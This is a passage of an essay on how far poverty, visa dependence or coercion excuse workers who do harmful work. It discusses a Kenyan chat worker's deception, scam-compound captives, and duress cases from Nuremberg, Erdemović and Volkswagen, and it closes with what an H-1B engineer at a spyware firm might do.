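A project that campaigns for data workers published this account, which consists of one man's testimony and his interviews with seven colleagues. It can't show how typical his experience was, but he had little to gain by confessing to the deception, and other reporting supports what he says about the pay. 404 Media's *'AI Is African Intelligence'* reports that Kenyan data workers often earn a few dollars a day, and that Asia and others developed insomnia and post-traumatic stress disorder.

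Asia's two jobs should be judged differently. Labelling images is not usually wrong, and someone who annotates pornography for an AI company eight hours a day needs better protection more than an excuse. The chat work was wrong, and Asia played a central part in it because he told the lies himself. The lies harmed some users more than others. Someone who paid for a few evenings of flirting lost little, but some users told him they were afraid of dying alone, and they may have kept paying for months because they believed him.

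He seems to have a strong partial excuse. His hardship was serious and lasting, he had looked hard for other work, and his rent was already late when he found out what the job was. The non-disclosure agreement also kept him from explaining the problem to his wife, who might have helped him find a way out.

Asia eventually quit, and he is now secretary general of the Data Labelers Association, which campaigns for better pay and an end to harsh non-disclosure agreements. His quitting does not show that he could have left at any time. He told 404 Media that his body had stopped functioning, and people who quit because they are breaking down may be no more able to afford it than before.

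He also suspects that the company used his conversations to train AI companions, or that some users thought they were already talking to one. The company never told him, so he still doesn't know whether he helped train a chatbot, and he is hardly to blame if he did.

### Inside the scam compounds

Criminal groups in South-East Asia run online frauds, including romance scams, from compounds where they hold people captive. Some of these captives do work much like Asia's own, under far worse pressure. OHCHR's *A Wicked Problem* (2026), a report by the UN human rights office based partly on remote interviews with 19 survivors, describes walled sites with barbed wire and armed guards, some of them covering more than 500 acres. It also describes torture and managers who buy and sell people between compounds.

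Recruiters advertise well-paid jobs abroad, mostly on social media, and look for educated people who speak English. According to PBS's *Criminal gangs increasingly lure victims to work in online scam centers* (2026), criminal gangs then lock the recruits up, seize their identity documents and hold them through violence, threats and "debt bondage". But nearly three-quarters of the survivors in UN research said someone they trusted had recruited them, according to UNOG's *UN Human Rights Spokesperson Jeremy Laurence and Pia Oberio*.

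The figures need care because they count different things. OHCHR cites credible estimates of at least 300,000 people from 66 countries in the scam workforce, but that total includes managers and others who are there by choice. The UN's migration agency, the IOM, said in July 2026 that it was seeing victims from more than 80 countries (UN News, *Forced online scams*, 2026). PBS reported that the agency said gangs had trafficked hundreds of thousands of people, but DVB (2026), a Burmese news outlet, gave the agency's figure as tens of thousands. Nobody seems to have a reliable count of how many of the 300,000 are captives. OHCHR says one reason is that the authorities often fail to screen people properly after releasing them.

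A captive who sends fraudulent messages to avoid a beating has about as good an excuse as anyone in this report. The threat is severe and immediate, escape is dangerous, and the captive did nothing wrong by answering a job advertisement. The person who receives the messages may still lose their life savings. Scoop's *Hundreds Of Thousands Trafficked To Work As Online Scammers In SE Asia* quotes Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, who spoke in 2023 of "two sets of victims".

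Some workers probably knew they were going to run scams. OHCHR says recruiters deceived most of the workforce about the nature of the work, the conditions or both, so some may have expected the fraud but not to be locked in. It treats anyone whom recruiters deceived, coerced or threatened into this work as a victim of trafficking, and under the international definition their consent is legally irrelevant.

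Consent makes more difference to blame. A man might take the job knowing that he will be cheating lonely foreigners, then find that the guards have his passport. He is to blame for setting out to defraud people and for whatever he does willingly in the first few days. Once he asks to leave and the guards beat him, he has much the same excuse as the other captives, because he never agreed to be a prisoner. If he can walk out every evening and stays for the commission, he isn't a captive and isn't under duress. Poverty at home might still reduce his blame, but he would need Coppola's argument for that.

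A similar problem arises when the managers put a captive in charge of ten others. If she would have suffered for refusing, and she only hands out scripts, she is hardly more to blame than before. She is much more to blame if she takes a share of the money, goes into town alone, and reports people who miss their targets when she could have covered for them. In the worst case, she must beat another captive or be beaten herself. Her excuse is weaker there than it was for the messages, because she inflicts on someone else the injury she is trying to avoid. But few of us could be confident that we would have refused.

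### Compelled acts and punishment

Under the non-punishment principle, states should not punish trafficking victims for offences they committed as a direct consequence of being trafficked. The principle first appeared in UN guidelines and is also in article 14 of South-East Asia's regional convention against trafficking. In June 2026 UN member states agreed for the first time on a shared understanding of trafficking for forced criminality, according to *Forced into Crime* (2026), a statement by ICAT, a group of UN and other international agencies. The member states recognised that people forced to offend in this way are victims and that states must treat them as such.

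Many states still arrest, deport or prosecute trafficking victims for offences they committed as a result of being trafficked. The Inter-Agency Coordination Group against Trafficking in Persons (ICAT) wants governments to write protection from such punishment into national law, apply it at every stage of a case, and clear the records of victims already convicted. These measures don't help victims whom the police never identify.

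The principle covers only acts that follow directly from the trafficking. It covers a captive who steals from strangers because a guard is standing over her, but if she escapes and later sells the list of targets for her own profit, she commits a new offence that the principle does not cover.

The principle also leaves open whether the act was wrong, and how wrong. ICAT wants states to address forced criminality "irrespective of the gravity of the offences involved", whereas duress, on most theories, depends on how bad the act was compared with the threat. If guards force a captive to injure someone badly, the captive might therefore deserve protection from prosecution and still bear some blame.

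The excuse of forced labour does not cover most workers who cite poverty or visa status, so they need an ordinary excuse instead. New Media Services told Asia very little about the job before he took it, but nothing in his account suggests that anyone held him there by force. The H-1B engineer can resign at any time, though doing so would put their immigration status at risk.

### Blame for employers, recruiters and states

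Those who pressure workers into doing harm are to blame for both the pressure and the harm. People who defend these workers often say that the blame should move to those above them, but the guilt of those above doesn't by itself clear the worker. New Media Services supplied the false profiles, required the deception and silenced the people who carried it out. If Asia had been rich and had taken the job for fun, he would have been far guiltier, but the company would have been just as guilty of deceiving its users.

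Recruiters can be harder to judge than employers. A friend who passes on an advertisement in good faith has done nothing wrong, while one who collects a fee and knows about the guards is a trafficker. Someone inside a compound might recruit a cousin in the hope of being released. That person would be both a victim of the gang and partly to blame for what happens to the cousin.

Subcontracting makes it harder to see who is responsible. In Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Kenya*, Jessica Pidoux, director of the non-profit Personaldata.io, says subcontractors can profit from hiring in countries that enforce workers' rights less strictly. Content moderators in Kenya brought a class action for exploitation against both Sama and its client Meta, which has said it requires its partners to provide "industry-leading conditions". A client that sets the price and the deadlines is still partly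 to blame when it uses a contractor. But moderators mostly remove harmful material, so these companies may have to answer for how they treated the workers rather than for the work itself.

States can also contribute to crime, and ICAT says that corruption and official complicity shield the scam compounds and help them grow. Coppola describes a proposal by the legal scholar Marie Manikis that courts assess the state's contribution to a crime separately from the offender's reduced guilt. The court could then require the state to help repair the harm it had done. Keeping the two judgments separate seems right for harmful work as well.

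ICAT asks the police to concentrate on those who organise, finance and profit from the scams. That makes sense even where some of the workers share the blame. OHCHR reports that compounds often reopen or relocate soon after a raid and quickly replace the workers who were released, so a raid that catches only workers may just lead the compounds to recruit more people.

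## How courts have treated fear, poverty and job loss

Courts almost never acquit defendants on the ground that they would have lost a job, a visa or a home if they had refused to commit the crime. But judges have dealt with many defendants who said they had to do it, and have usually had better evidence than the public has of what those defendants feared and how they got into that position.

### Duress and necessity

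The encyclopedia article *Excuse* describes a chiropractor accused of filing false medical claims who said a gangster had threatened to kill him if he didn't. The defence of duress exists for cases like this. The main American version is section 2.09 of the Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute published in 1962 as a pattern for state laws. It excuses people who were coerced by the use or threat of "unlawful force" against themselves or someone else, if "a person of reasonable firmness" in their situation couldn't have resisted. People lose the defence if they recklessly put themselves in a situation where such coercion was probable.

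The Code's official commentary, quoted in the treatise chapter *Model Penal Code*, says it is hypocritical to hold people to a standard that judges can't say they would meet themselves. Hawaii copied the section almost word for word. The commentary in Hawaii State Legislature's *Duress* says criminal law ought not to condemn what most people would do in similar circumstances. That reasoning could cover many frightened employees, but the requirement of force excludes them. New York's statute, in New York State Senate's *Duress*, is even stricter because it requires "unlawful physical force", either used or imminent.

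A manager who says "build this or you're fired" is not threatening force. In many American states, it is unlawful to fire someone for refusing to commit a crime. A worker fired for refusing can claim compensation, but the rule gives no defence to a worker who commits the crime to keep the job.

Courts also don't count a tempting offer as duress. Finkelstein, in *Duress*, gives the example of a destitute person who is offered a well-paid job and will break the law to get it. She adds that courts generally exclude harm that isn't physical, such as distress or a ruined reputation, and expect people to take any reasonable chance to escape. One doctor who had written false prescriptions couldn't plead duress because she had passed up such a chance.

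English courts accept duress as a defence only if there was a threat of death or serious injury to the defendant, their close family or someone they are responsible for. According to the Crown Prosecution Service's *Defences* (2018), the defendant must have reasonably believed the threat, and it must have been likely to make a sober person of reasonable firmness give in too. The danger must also be close at hand. One defendant lost the defence because he could have gone to the police at any time over two and a half years. Duress is never a defence to murder in England.

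In House of Lords' *R v Hasan (Aytach)* (2005), the defendant had worked as a driver and minder for a woman who ran an escort agency. He admitted breaking into a house with a knife to rob a safe, but said that her violent boyfriend had threatened to harm his family. The trial judge gave the jury four questions, which in shortened form were:

1. Did he act because he genuinely believed that his family would otherwise suffer serious harm or death?
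2. Would a reasonable person of his age and background have done the same?
3. Could he have avoided it without harm coming to his family?
4. Had he voluntarily put himself where he knew he was likely to face threats?

The jury convicted him, and he received nine years. The Court of Appeal overturned the conviction, but the House of Lords restored it and made the fourth question stricter. A defendant now loses the defence if he ought to have foreseen that the criminals he associated with might threaten him with violence.

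The H-1B engineer would fail the first question, because nobody has threatened to hurt her family. She would do better on the fourth, because an employer that fires people isn't a criminal gang. A worker who would face torture after deportation comes closer to meeting the English test, but could probably apply for asylum, and a court would ask why they hadn't.

English judges treat necessity as much the same defence as duress, except that the danger comes from the situation instead of from someone's demand. In *R v Martin*, from the late 1980s, a disqualified driver took his stepson to work after the young man overslept and risked losing his job. The driver's wife was threatening to kill herself if he didn't. The Court of Appeal held that the trial judge should have let a jury consider the defence because of the suicide threat. The risk to the job would not have been enough.

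The Model Penal Code's separate defence of necessity, or "choice of evils", doesn't require physical danger. But the harm a person avoids must be greater than the harm the law was meant to prevent, and breaking the law must be the only way to avoid it. The defence would fail for an engineer who helped a ministry jail journalists in order to keep her visa, because jailing them is a greater harm than losing a visa. She would very likely also have had a lawful way to avoid losing it.

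### Hunger and homelessness

In *Southwark London Borough Council v Williams* (1971), people in desperate need of housing had moved into empty houses owned by a London council. The Court of Appeal rejected their defence of necessity. The judges described the occupiers' need as "an obstinate and longstanding state of affairs" rather than an immediate peril. They also thought politicians should decide how to use empty council houses.

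Lord Denning, one of the judges, warned that if homelessness excused trespass, nobody's house would be safe, and that if hunger excused theft, all kinds of disorder would follow. He hoped that charitable people would help the hungry and the homeless.

This is an argument for a firm rule. It has little bearing on how much blame the squatters deserved, and they had hardly hurt anyone. A Washington State court had reasoned similarly in *State v. Moe* (1933), after unemployed people took groceries from a shop during the Depression. It held that economic necessity had never been a defence to a crime, because accepting it would let individuals take the law into their own hands.

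Italy's highest court was more lenient in 2016, when it threw out the conviction of Roman Ostriakov, a homeless Ukrainian who had taken about four euros' worth of cheese and sausage from a supermarket in Genoa. The judges accepted that he had needed food immediately. The decision shows that a legal system can excuse a hungry person without excusing every thief, but it would be of little help to a worker who takes a salary for months to build spyware.

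A plea that fails as a defence can still reduce the punishment. In 1884 an English court convicted two shipwrecked sailors of murder for killing and eating their cabin boy. The only sentence available was death, but the Crown reduced it to six months in prison. Judges now have much more freedom over sentences for most crimes, and they may treat fear of losing a job or a family's right to stay in the country as mitigation. How much it counts depends on the judge and the seriousness of the crime.

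### Flick, Krupp and the gas technician

After the Second World War, American military tribunals at Nuremberg tried German industrialists for using forced labour. Many defendants pleaded necessity, which in these trials included fear of the Nazi state. According to the ICTY's *The Prosecutor v. Drazen Erdemovic* (1996), a UN commission later studied about 2,000 decisions by post-war military tribunals. It found that duress always required an immediate, serious and irreparable danger, no adequate means of escape, and a response that was not disproportionate to the evil.

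Friedrich Flick, who ran a coal and steel group, stood trial in 1947 with five associates. The tribunal accepted that the government had set production quotas, allocated the labourers and was ready to punish anyone who obstructed the programme. Refusing would therefore have put the defendants in "clear and present" danger, and the tribunal acquitted four of the six on the forced-labour charge.

The tribunal convicted Flick and his nephew Bernhard Weiss. With Flick's approval, Weiss had sought a larger production quota of freight cars for one of their plants, and Russian prisoners of war to help build them. Nobody had forced the two men to ask for extra work, so they couldn't blame the state for it. Kurt Prüfer would also have had difficulty blaming the state, because he improved the Auschwitz ovens in his free time.

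Alfried Krupp and eleven officials of his arms company made a similar plea before different judges and lost. The tribunal found that the state had not overcome their will, because they had wanted to do what the state wanted. It thought that if they had refused, Krupp would probably have lost control of his plant and the officials their positions. The forced labourers they used suffered hunger, air raids and the danger of death. The judges said that even in a concentration camp, the defendants would have been no worse off than these labourers. The tribunal convicted eleven of the twelve defendants. It sentenced Krupp to twelve years in prison and ordered him to forfeit all his property.

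The second part of that reasoning matters most to people who fear for their jobs, because it would apply even to someone who hated the work. Losing a job would presumably have hurt a clerk with hungry children more than a Krupp director, but the harm to the labourers was so severe that even the clerk's job could hardly have outweighed it.

It is harder to explain why Flick's associates did so much better than the Krupp defendants, since both companies operated under the same police state. Krupp's eagerness for forced labour probably explains some of the difference, and the different judges may explain the rest.

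In March 1946 a British military court in Hamburg tried three men from Tesch & Stabenow, a pest-control firm that supplied Zyklon B, the gas the SS used to murder people at Auschwitz. The court sentenced the owner, Bruno Tesch, and his deputy, Karl Weinbacher, to death for supplying the gas while knowing its purpose. It acquitted Joachim Drosihn, the firm's senior gassing technician.

The court gave no written reasons, but its legal adviser had told it to ask whether Drosihn could influence or prevent the supply of gas to Auschwitz. If he couldn't, knowing how the gas was used would not make him guilty. So the court probably acquitted him because he had no power over the supply, not because of fear or need.

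Drosihn's acquittal doesn't clear every technician. It is little help to the engineer who writes the code that copies messages, because she makes the harmful part of the product herself. It might help someone who maintains the company's login service and has no say over who buys the spyware. Kutz would count a knowing participant as complicit even if they could change nothing, but a court deciding whether to hang a man has reason to use a narrower test.

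### Dražen Erdemović

Dražen Erdemović, a Bosnian Croat trained as a locksmith, had already served in two other armies in the Bosnian war when he went to Republika Srpska, the Serb-held part of Bosnia. He expected to meet a man who would give him identity papers so that he and his wife could go to Switzerland, but the man never came. In April 1994, after about five months of trying to avoid the war, Erdemović joined the Bosnian Serb army. He told the ICTY, the UN tribunal for war crimes in the former Yugoslavia, that he needed money for food, papers to travel, and some status as a Croat in Serb territory. He chose a sabotage unit that included other non-Serbs, and said it blew up artillery and did not kill people.

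On 16 July 1995 the army sent Erdemović and seven others from his unit to a farm near Pilica. He said he learned only there that buses were bringing unarmed Muslim men and boys from Srebrenica, and that he and the others were to shoot them. When he objected, his commander told him to hand over his rifle and stand in line with the victims. The shooting lasted from about 10 a.m. until 3 p.m., and Erdemović estimated that he killed seventy people.

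Dražen Erdemović confessed to his part in the Srebrenica massacre before any investigator knew of it. He pleaded guilty to a crime against humanity, and in November 1996 the trial judges sentenced him to ten years in prison. They were willing to consider duress as a full defence in principle, but found that he hadn't proved the circumstances it required.

Five appeal judges ruled by three to two that a soldier who kills innocent people cannot use duress as a complete defence, according to ICTY's *Erdemovic case* (1997), the tribunal's summary of the ruling. Gabrielle Kirk McDonald and Lal Chand Vohrah thought that such a defence would let commanders give their men immunity just by threatening them. They also argued that soldiers accept the risk of death as part of their work. But they accepted that a person who acts under duress is less blameworthy, and said that some might deserve no punishment.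 Haopei Li, the third judge in the majority, agreed that duress could only reduce the sentence.

Ninian Stephen disagreed. The old English rule was that a person should die rather than kill an innocent, but he pointed out that the rule rests on the assumption that refusing might save the victim. By Erdemović's account, the other soldiers would have killed the men anyway. Antonio Cassese, who also dissented from the ICTY ruling, thought duress could be a defence if Erdemović's only real choice was to die or to help kill men whom the other soldiers would have killed anyway.

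The argument that "someone else would do it" is much more persuasive in this case than at the spyware company. The other executioners were already there with rifles, whereas the company would have to find and train a replacement for an engineer who left.

Cassese would also have denied Erdemović the defence of duress if he knew or should have known when he joined the unit that it intended to commit war crimes, or if he found out later and failed to leave. The same reasoning counts against an engineer who learns about the ministry and then turns down a harmless sponsor.

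The appeal judges sent the case back for a different reason. In *Joint Separate Opinion of Judge McDonald and Judge Vohrah*, McDonald and Vohrah (1997) found that nobody had properly explained to Erdemović what pleading guilty meant. They also considered a war crime less serious than a crime against humanity, all else being equal. In 1998 he pleaded guilty to a war crime instead. The prosecution and defence jointly recommended seven years, and the new trial judges gave him five.

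In *Prosecutor v. Dražen Erdemović* (1998), the ICTY judges accepted that Erdemović had faced a real risk of death, writing that "he had to kill or be killed". But the threat can't explain the whole reduction in his sentence, because the charge had also changed and the judges gave weight to his confession, remorse and help to investigators.

The judges were less convinced that he had been helpless at other times. He said he had to join the Bosnian Serb army "to feed my family" and had no choice about taking part in the Srebrenica operation. Yet he had once persuaded fellow soldiers to spare a former colleague, and after the killings at the farm he refused to take part in more at a hall in Pilica. The judges concluded that he could act once he had weighed his options. Someone who had no choice at one point may still have had choices before and after it.

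### James Liang's job

James Liang's case is much closer to ordinary engineering work. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen Engineer Sentenced for His Role in Conspiracy to Cheat U.S. Emissions*, he joined Volkswagen in 1983 and worked on diesel engines in Germany. In about 2006 he and his colleagues began designing an engine for the American market. When they realised it couldn't meet US emissions limits, they designed software that detected official tests so that the car would pass them. Liang's task was to calibrate the software to recognise the driving patterns used in those tests.

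In May 2008 he moved to the United States to help launch the cars, and he later held the title of Leader of Diesel Competence at a test centre in California. He attended some of the meetings where colleagues lied to regulators. He also helped his colleagues keep lying after an independent study found that the cars' emissions were more than 30 times higher on the road than in the laboratory. The fraud involved nearly 600,000 vehicles.

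Liang pleaded guilty to conspiracy and helped prosecutors build cases against others. At his sentencing in August 2017, his lawyer said Liang was not "greedy or immoral" and had followed orders to keep his job and support his family (Los Angeles Times, *Volkswagen engineer gets prison term and $200,000 fine in emissions-cheating case*, 2017). The defence also blamed "a misguided loyalty to his employer" (The Wall Street Journal, *VW Engineer Is Sentenced*). These explanations don't fit together very well, because a loyal employee may go along with a fraud even if no one threatens his job.

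The defence asked for the Volkswagen engineer to serve 21 months of house arrest, according to Taylor's *Volkswagen Dieselgate engineer jailed* (2017). Prosecutors wanted 36 months in prison and a $20,000 fine. Judge Sean Cox sentenced him to 40 months in prison and fined him $200,000. CGTN's *VW engineer sentenced to 40-month prison term in diesel case* reports that Cox called the scheme a "stunning fraud on the American consumer" and hoped the sentence would deter other engineers and executives.

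Cox said he had given Liang credit for cooperating, but his reported remarks include nothing about credit for Liang's fear of losing his job. The federal sentencing guidelines of the time allowed lighter sentences for serious coercion, but not for personal financial difficulties. Judges didn't have to follow the guidelines, so Cox could still have given that fear some weight. That December he sentenced Oliver Schmidt, a more senior Volkswagen manager, to seven years. Schmidt's longer sentence is consistent with the defence's point that Liang wasn't the mastermind.

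Liang was a German citizen who faced deportation to Germany after prison. Immigration status can't explain why he helped design the software, because he did that in Germany. His status might have made it harder for him to stop after 2008, but his lawyer reportedly cited his job and family, not a visa.

His case also shows the risk of breaking the law to protect one's immigration status. In the United States, a noncitizen convicted of fraud can be deported if the victims lost more than $10,000, and can be barred from returning for life. An H-1B worker who is dismissed might be able to return later with another sponsor.

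### What moral judgment can take from law

Anyone judging a worker can learn from courts, because they test a plea against evidence. They ask whether the threat changed what the person did, whether there was another way out, and whether the person sought more of the work than anyone demanded. These questions apply equally well to someone who fears losing a visa and someone threatened with a gun.

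The limits that courts set are harder to apply outside court. In England, a credible threat to break an engineer's leg that evening could support a defence of duress, but the certainty that her family would have to leave the country could not, even though most people would probably prefer the broken leg. Courts draw the line at physical injury partly because people face so many kinds of pressure, and judges need a rule they can apply to strangers. A colleague who knows the family can fully consider what leaving would mean for them, and can blame the engineer somewhat less without having to decide whether to acquit her.

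The need to deter other people doesn't make a defendant guiltier either, though it may be a good reason for a longer prison sentence. Cox, for example, wanted other engineers to take notice of Liang's sentence. Politics can also affect punishment. In 1951 the American High Commissioner in Germany released Krupp and returned his property, though Krupp was no less guilty of what he had done to the labourers.

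For these reasons, the length of a prison sentence is a poor measure of blame. Erdemović received 60 months for killing about seventy people, and Liang received 40 months for helping to cheat on an emissions test.

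## What a worker under pressure still owes

Courts judge past actions, but most workers who cite pressure as an excuse still have the job, so they also have to decide what to do next. An excuse that was good at first may weaken within months.

An excuse covers particular acts at a particular time. If the H-1B engineer at the spyware company was too afraid of dismissal to refuse in January, a green card granted later removes her excuse only for what she does from then on.

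### One engineer's excuse, 2027 to 2030

Suppose, as before, that she has $30,000, saves $2,500 a month, and has no other offer. Suppose also that she comes from a country without a long green-card queue and that the 60-day grace period remains in force.

- 4 January 2027: Her manager asks her to extend the spyware. If the company dismissed her and nobody else sponsored her, the family would arrive home with $2,600. Her excuse is at its best, but she should ask for other work and start applying elsewhere.
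- 5 July 2027: She has saved another $15,000, so the family would arrive home with $17,600, enough for more than eleven months there. They would still lose their life in the United States, but they no longer risk destitution. Her excuse is somewhat weaker if she has applied steadily and failed, and much weaker if she hasn't applied at all.
- 20 September 2027: A harmless company offers her a job with take-home pay of $8,000 and can file a petition within three weeks. Her family spends $6,500. She would have to restart a green-card application that has barely begun. From mid-October she has almost no excuse for staying.
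- 4 March 2030: Suppose that offer never came, and she now gets her green card. She has $125,000, which would cover a 14-month search even if she paid for her own health insurance. She may need a few months to find a job, but she can't cite her visa any more.

An excuse can also get stronger. If the government abolished the grace period in spring 2027, or her husband fell ill and needed the company's health plan, she might have a better excuse in July than in January.

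According to Tech Workers Coalition's *Immigrant rights are labor rights* (2025), a worker typically spends six years on an H-1B before reaching the green-card stage, and finding a new sponsor within 60 days is "close to impossible". The second claim is probably too pessimistic, and it applies to people who have already lost their jobs. A worker who is still employed can look for a new sponsor during those six years, so never having looked is harder to justify.

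She could easily keep postponing her departure, first until the green card, then until the bonus, then until the end of the school year. To guard against this, she could write down in January what would make her leave, such as any sponsored offer that covers the family's costs. People who stay to campaign face the same risk. Hasan Ibraheem, a former Google engineer, warns that organising "does not absolve you of complicity indefinitely".

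### From asking for another team to resigning

An engineer with a good excuse for keeping the job is still obliged to do something about the work. There are several options, and the law protects some much more than others.

There is little evidence about which of these actions work. Abdalla (2025), in *$100,000 or the Robot Gets it! Tech Workers' Resistance Guide*, asked current and recently departed staff of Google and Microsoft to compare 37 kinds of action. They saw four at a time and picked the most and least effective, then the most and least risky. An action's score was the share of times they picked it as highest minus the share of times they picked it as lowest. The rankings were consistent, but only five people finished the whole set, and all the raters had taken part in such actions. The scores therefore measure what experienced campaigners believe about the actions, which may differ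 from their real effects and risks.

**Asking for reassignment** usually requires the least sacrifice. American law gives most workers no right to a different assignment. The main exception is for sincere religious objections, which an employer must accommodate unless that would substantially burden the business. Federal rules treat moral convictions of similar strength the same way. For a visa holder, the choice of new team matters because very different duties or an office in another city may require a new petition. Reassignment ends her part in the spying, but it helps the journalists only if the company struggles to replace her.

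**Declining the task** is riskier. Many states forbid firing someone for refusing to commit a crime, but selling spyware to a foreign ministry may be legal. If it is, the company can generally fire her for refusing. She would then have 60 days to find a new sponsor, so it makes sense to start looking before she refuses. A refusal can occasionally end a project, as one more or less did with the garment-factory tracker that Widder and Nafus describe.

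**Objecting internally** is only partly protected under the H-1B visa rules. An employer may not retaliate against a worker who reports a suspected breach of those rules, whether to the employer or to anyone else, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Fact Sheet #62R* (2016). The rules therefore protect the engineer if she complains that the company underpays its H-1B staff, but not if she complains that the ministry will jail journalists.

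Internal objections often get nowhere. Employees at the networking company Cisco who opposed its work for the Israeli military circulated an open letter and emailed the chief executive. Cisco responded in March 2025 by banning discussion of the conflict in company-wide channels, according to an employee quoted in Lazare's *AI's Rise is Being Fueled by the Sprawling U.S. Military State*. In *I've Worked at Google for Decades. I'm Sickened by What It's Doing*, Emma Jackson (2025) describes using Google's official channels for years before going public. Objecting still makes it harder for managers to say later that they didn't know.

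**Joining colleagues** has worked at least once on a large scale. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, a Pentagon project that used AI to analyse drone footage, and Google didn't renew its contract. Abdalla's raters considered building a community of workers one of the most effective actions and mostly low in risk, but they thought forming a union was dangerous.

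Federal labour law protects most employees who act together over pay and working conditions. According to a U.S. Department of Justice fact sheet, retaliation for using workplace rights is unlawful whatever the worker's immigration status. It is less clear whether the law protects a protest about who the company's customers are. For a visa holder, even an illegal dismissal starts the 60-day grace period, and a legal case can take years.

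**Reporting to a regulator** protects a worker only if some law covers what they report. Since January 2026, California has protected certain AI safety staff who report catastrophic risks, but that wouldn't help someone at a spyware company. Under the federal rule on H-1B complaints, reproduced in FindLaw's *What protection do employees have from retaliation?*, a worker who suffers retaliation may be allowed to seek other work in the United States if they are "otherwise eligible to remain". That condition removes much of the protection the rule seems to offer. The government can also give some visa holders a work permit in "compelling circumstances", which include retaliation, but according to a commentary published by LexisNexis (2022), it had rarely done so.

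Reporting to a regulator can be effective, although Abdalla's raters thought that legal routes in general achieved little. Erika Cheung, who had worked in Theranos's laboratory, wrote to the federal agency that oversees such laboratories in 2015. Inspectors found serious problems, and the agency later revoked the laboratory's licence.

**Resigning** needs no legal protection, and it can harm the worker less than reporting if another sponsor is ready. Without one, it usually harms the worker more than any other choice. The raters ranked quitting near the top for risk but in the lower half for effectiveness. They thought quitting in open protest was much more effective than quitting quietly, and only slightly riskier.

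That difference in risk may not be small for someone on a visa. In April 2025 Vaniya Agrawal, a Microsoft engineer who had already handed in her notice, interrupted a speech by the chief executive. Microsoft then ended her employment immediately, eWeek reports. A citizen dismissed this way might lose some pay. An H-1B worker would also lose the remaining weeks of notice, which they could have used to find a new sponsor.

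The engineer should therefore try the low-risk options first, and she needs a specific reason for skipping one. Fear of deportation explains why she didn't denounce the company on television, but not why she never asked to work on the backup software, unless people who asked before her lost their jobs.

### Nolan's case for quitting

In an essay on ZNetwork, the journalist Hamilton Nolan argues that because bad employers rely on economic need to fill bad jobs, we should expect people who aren't desperate to turn those jobs down. He is answering the common objection that only privileged people are in a position to ask who should quit. The essay opens with protesters urging staff to quit Palantir, a data-analysis company that works for the US and Israeli militaries and for immigration enforcement. Nolan asks the company's well-paid engineers to resign, but not the building's doormen.

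This is persuasive if "privileged" means that the person would lose little by refusing. Education and salary are a poor guide to that. An engineer on an H-1B may earn four times as much as one of the doormen and still have far more to lose by resigning than a colleague who doesn't need a visa. Nolan says little about people whose right to stay in the country depends on their job.

Privilege also affects some duties more than others. Everyone has the same duty not to help a ministry hunt journalists, though a rich engineer has a worse excuse for breaking it. But people with more security can reasonably be asked to do more good, for example by campaigning, speaking in public or paying for a colleague's lawyer. Cholbi's idea of a fair share supports Nolan on this point.

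Nolan also distinguishes employers that are bad for now from those that are bad by nature. He thinks a reporter at *The New York Times* should stay and push for improvements, while one at Fox News should leave, because he considers deception the network's whole purpose. He places *The Washington Post* in between and admires the staff who fight for it. He is suspicious of people who say they are changing a company from inside, and asks whether they are "actually working and organizing and taking risks" or just like the salary.

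That last question is a good one, but the line between the two kinds of employer is hard to draw. Nolan's list of places to leave at once includes Palantir, the FBI, gambling apps and payday lenders, and many people would dispute some of these. The line also ignores what each person does at work. Palantir supplies software to a hospital in Maine, and the hospital says the software helps patients fight insurance denials. Nolan tells every Palantir engineer to quit today, even though one who works only on the hospital software contributes much less to deportations than one who builds the tracking system.

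A company's record is better evidence of whether it can be reformed than its supposed nature. Google looked reformable when it dropped Project Maven after staff objected, but in early 2025 it abandoned its pledge not to build AI for weapons or surveillance. Reform can also take longer than a worker's excuse for staying lasts. Black employees at Polaroid began a campaign in 1970 against the use of its equipment for South Africa's apartheid passbooks, and the company didn't leave the country until 1977. An employee who spent those seven years campaigning has a good answer to Nolan, unlike one who spent them making the equipment and hoping for the best.

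### Microsoft, Palantir and ICEout.tech

Hossam Nasr joined Microsoft in 2021, partly because a job in big tech was a mark of success in his field. He told Lazare he later discovered that the Israeli military used Azure, the cloud service he worked on. He helped start a staff campaign, No Azure for Apartheid, and in October 2024 he and Abdo Mohamed organised a lunchtime vigil at headquarters for Palestinians killed in Gaza. Microsoft fired both men by phone that evening, citing internal policy. They told the Associated Press, in a story carried by ABC News, that the vigil was similar to charity events the company had allowed.

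Mohamed had two months to find a sponsor, so he took a risk that a citizen beside him would not have faced. He was still campaigning in 2026. His example shows that some visa holders will act in public, but it would be perverse to require the same courage of everyone else.

In September 2025 Microsoft stopped providing some services to Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, after journalists revealed that the unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure. In May 2026 the company fired the head of its Israeli subsidiary. Nasr sees this as a direct result of the organising. The protests probably helped, but the September decision came straight after the journalists' investigation. Most of Microsoft's business with the Israeli military continues.

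In May 2025, thirteen people who had already left Palantir, including engineers, managers and a member of the privacy team, signed a letter condemning the company's work for the Trump administration. NPR reported the letter a few weeks after Palantir agreed to a $30 million deal to give the immigration agency ICE a "near real-time" view of migrants' movements. The signatories hoped for a "domino effect" in Silicon Valley. They were few compared with Palantir's staff of about 4,000, and the company has continued to work openly with ICE.

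Unlike current employees, former employees no longer risk being dismissed or losing their sponsorship. But Palantir asks most people who leave to sign an agreement not to disparage it, and many still own its shares. So thirteen signatures may understate how many people agreed.

The ICEout.tech letter of January 2026 began circulating after an ICE agent killed a US citizen, Renee Good, in Minneapolis. Border Patrol agents killed another, Alex Pretti, there later that month. The letter asked chief executives to call the White House and demand that ICE leave American cities, to cancel their contracts with the agency, and to speak out publicly. More than 450 employees had signed when Santa Cruz Works' *ICEout.tech* printed the text, and public signatures later passed 2,000.

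Eight large companies, including Google and Amazon, didn't reply when asked for comment, according to Axios' *Tech workers urge CEOs to condemn ICE* (2026). Most chief executives said nothing publicly, though those of Apple and OpenAI reportedly sent staff memos calling for de-escalation. The letter gave worried employees a way to find each other, but its three demands went largely unmet.

A Google employee quoted in The Verge's *'Shut up and focus on the mission'* (2026) could imagine a colleague on an H-1B "feeling very vulnerable about talking too much". She was speculating about others, but the fear has a basis. USCIS, which decides H-1B petitions, belongs to the same department as ICE. A worker on an H-1B who signs a public letter against ICE may need a visa renewed the next year by the State Department, which has reviewed H-1B applicants' social media since December 2025. OPB's *Apple,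 Google tell workers on visas to avoid leaving the U.S* (2025) reports that both companies advised some staff on visas that month not to leave the country, because a routine renewal abroad could strand them for months.

### Who should go first

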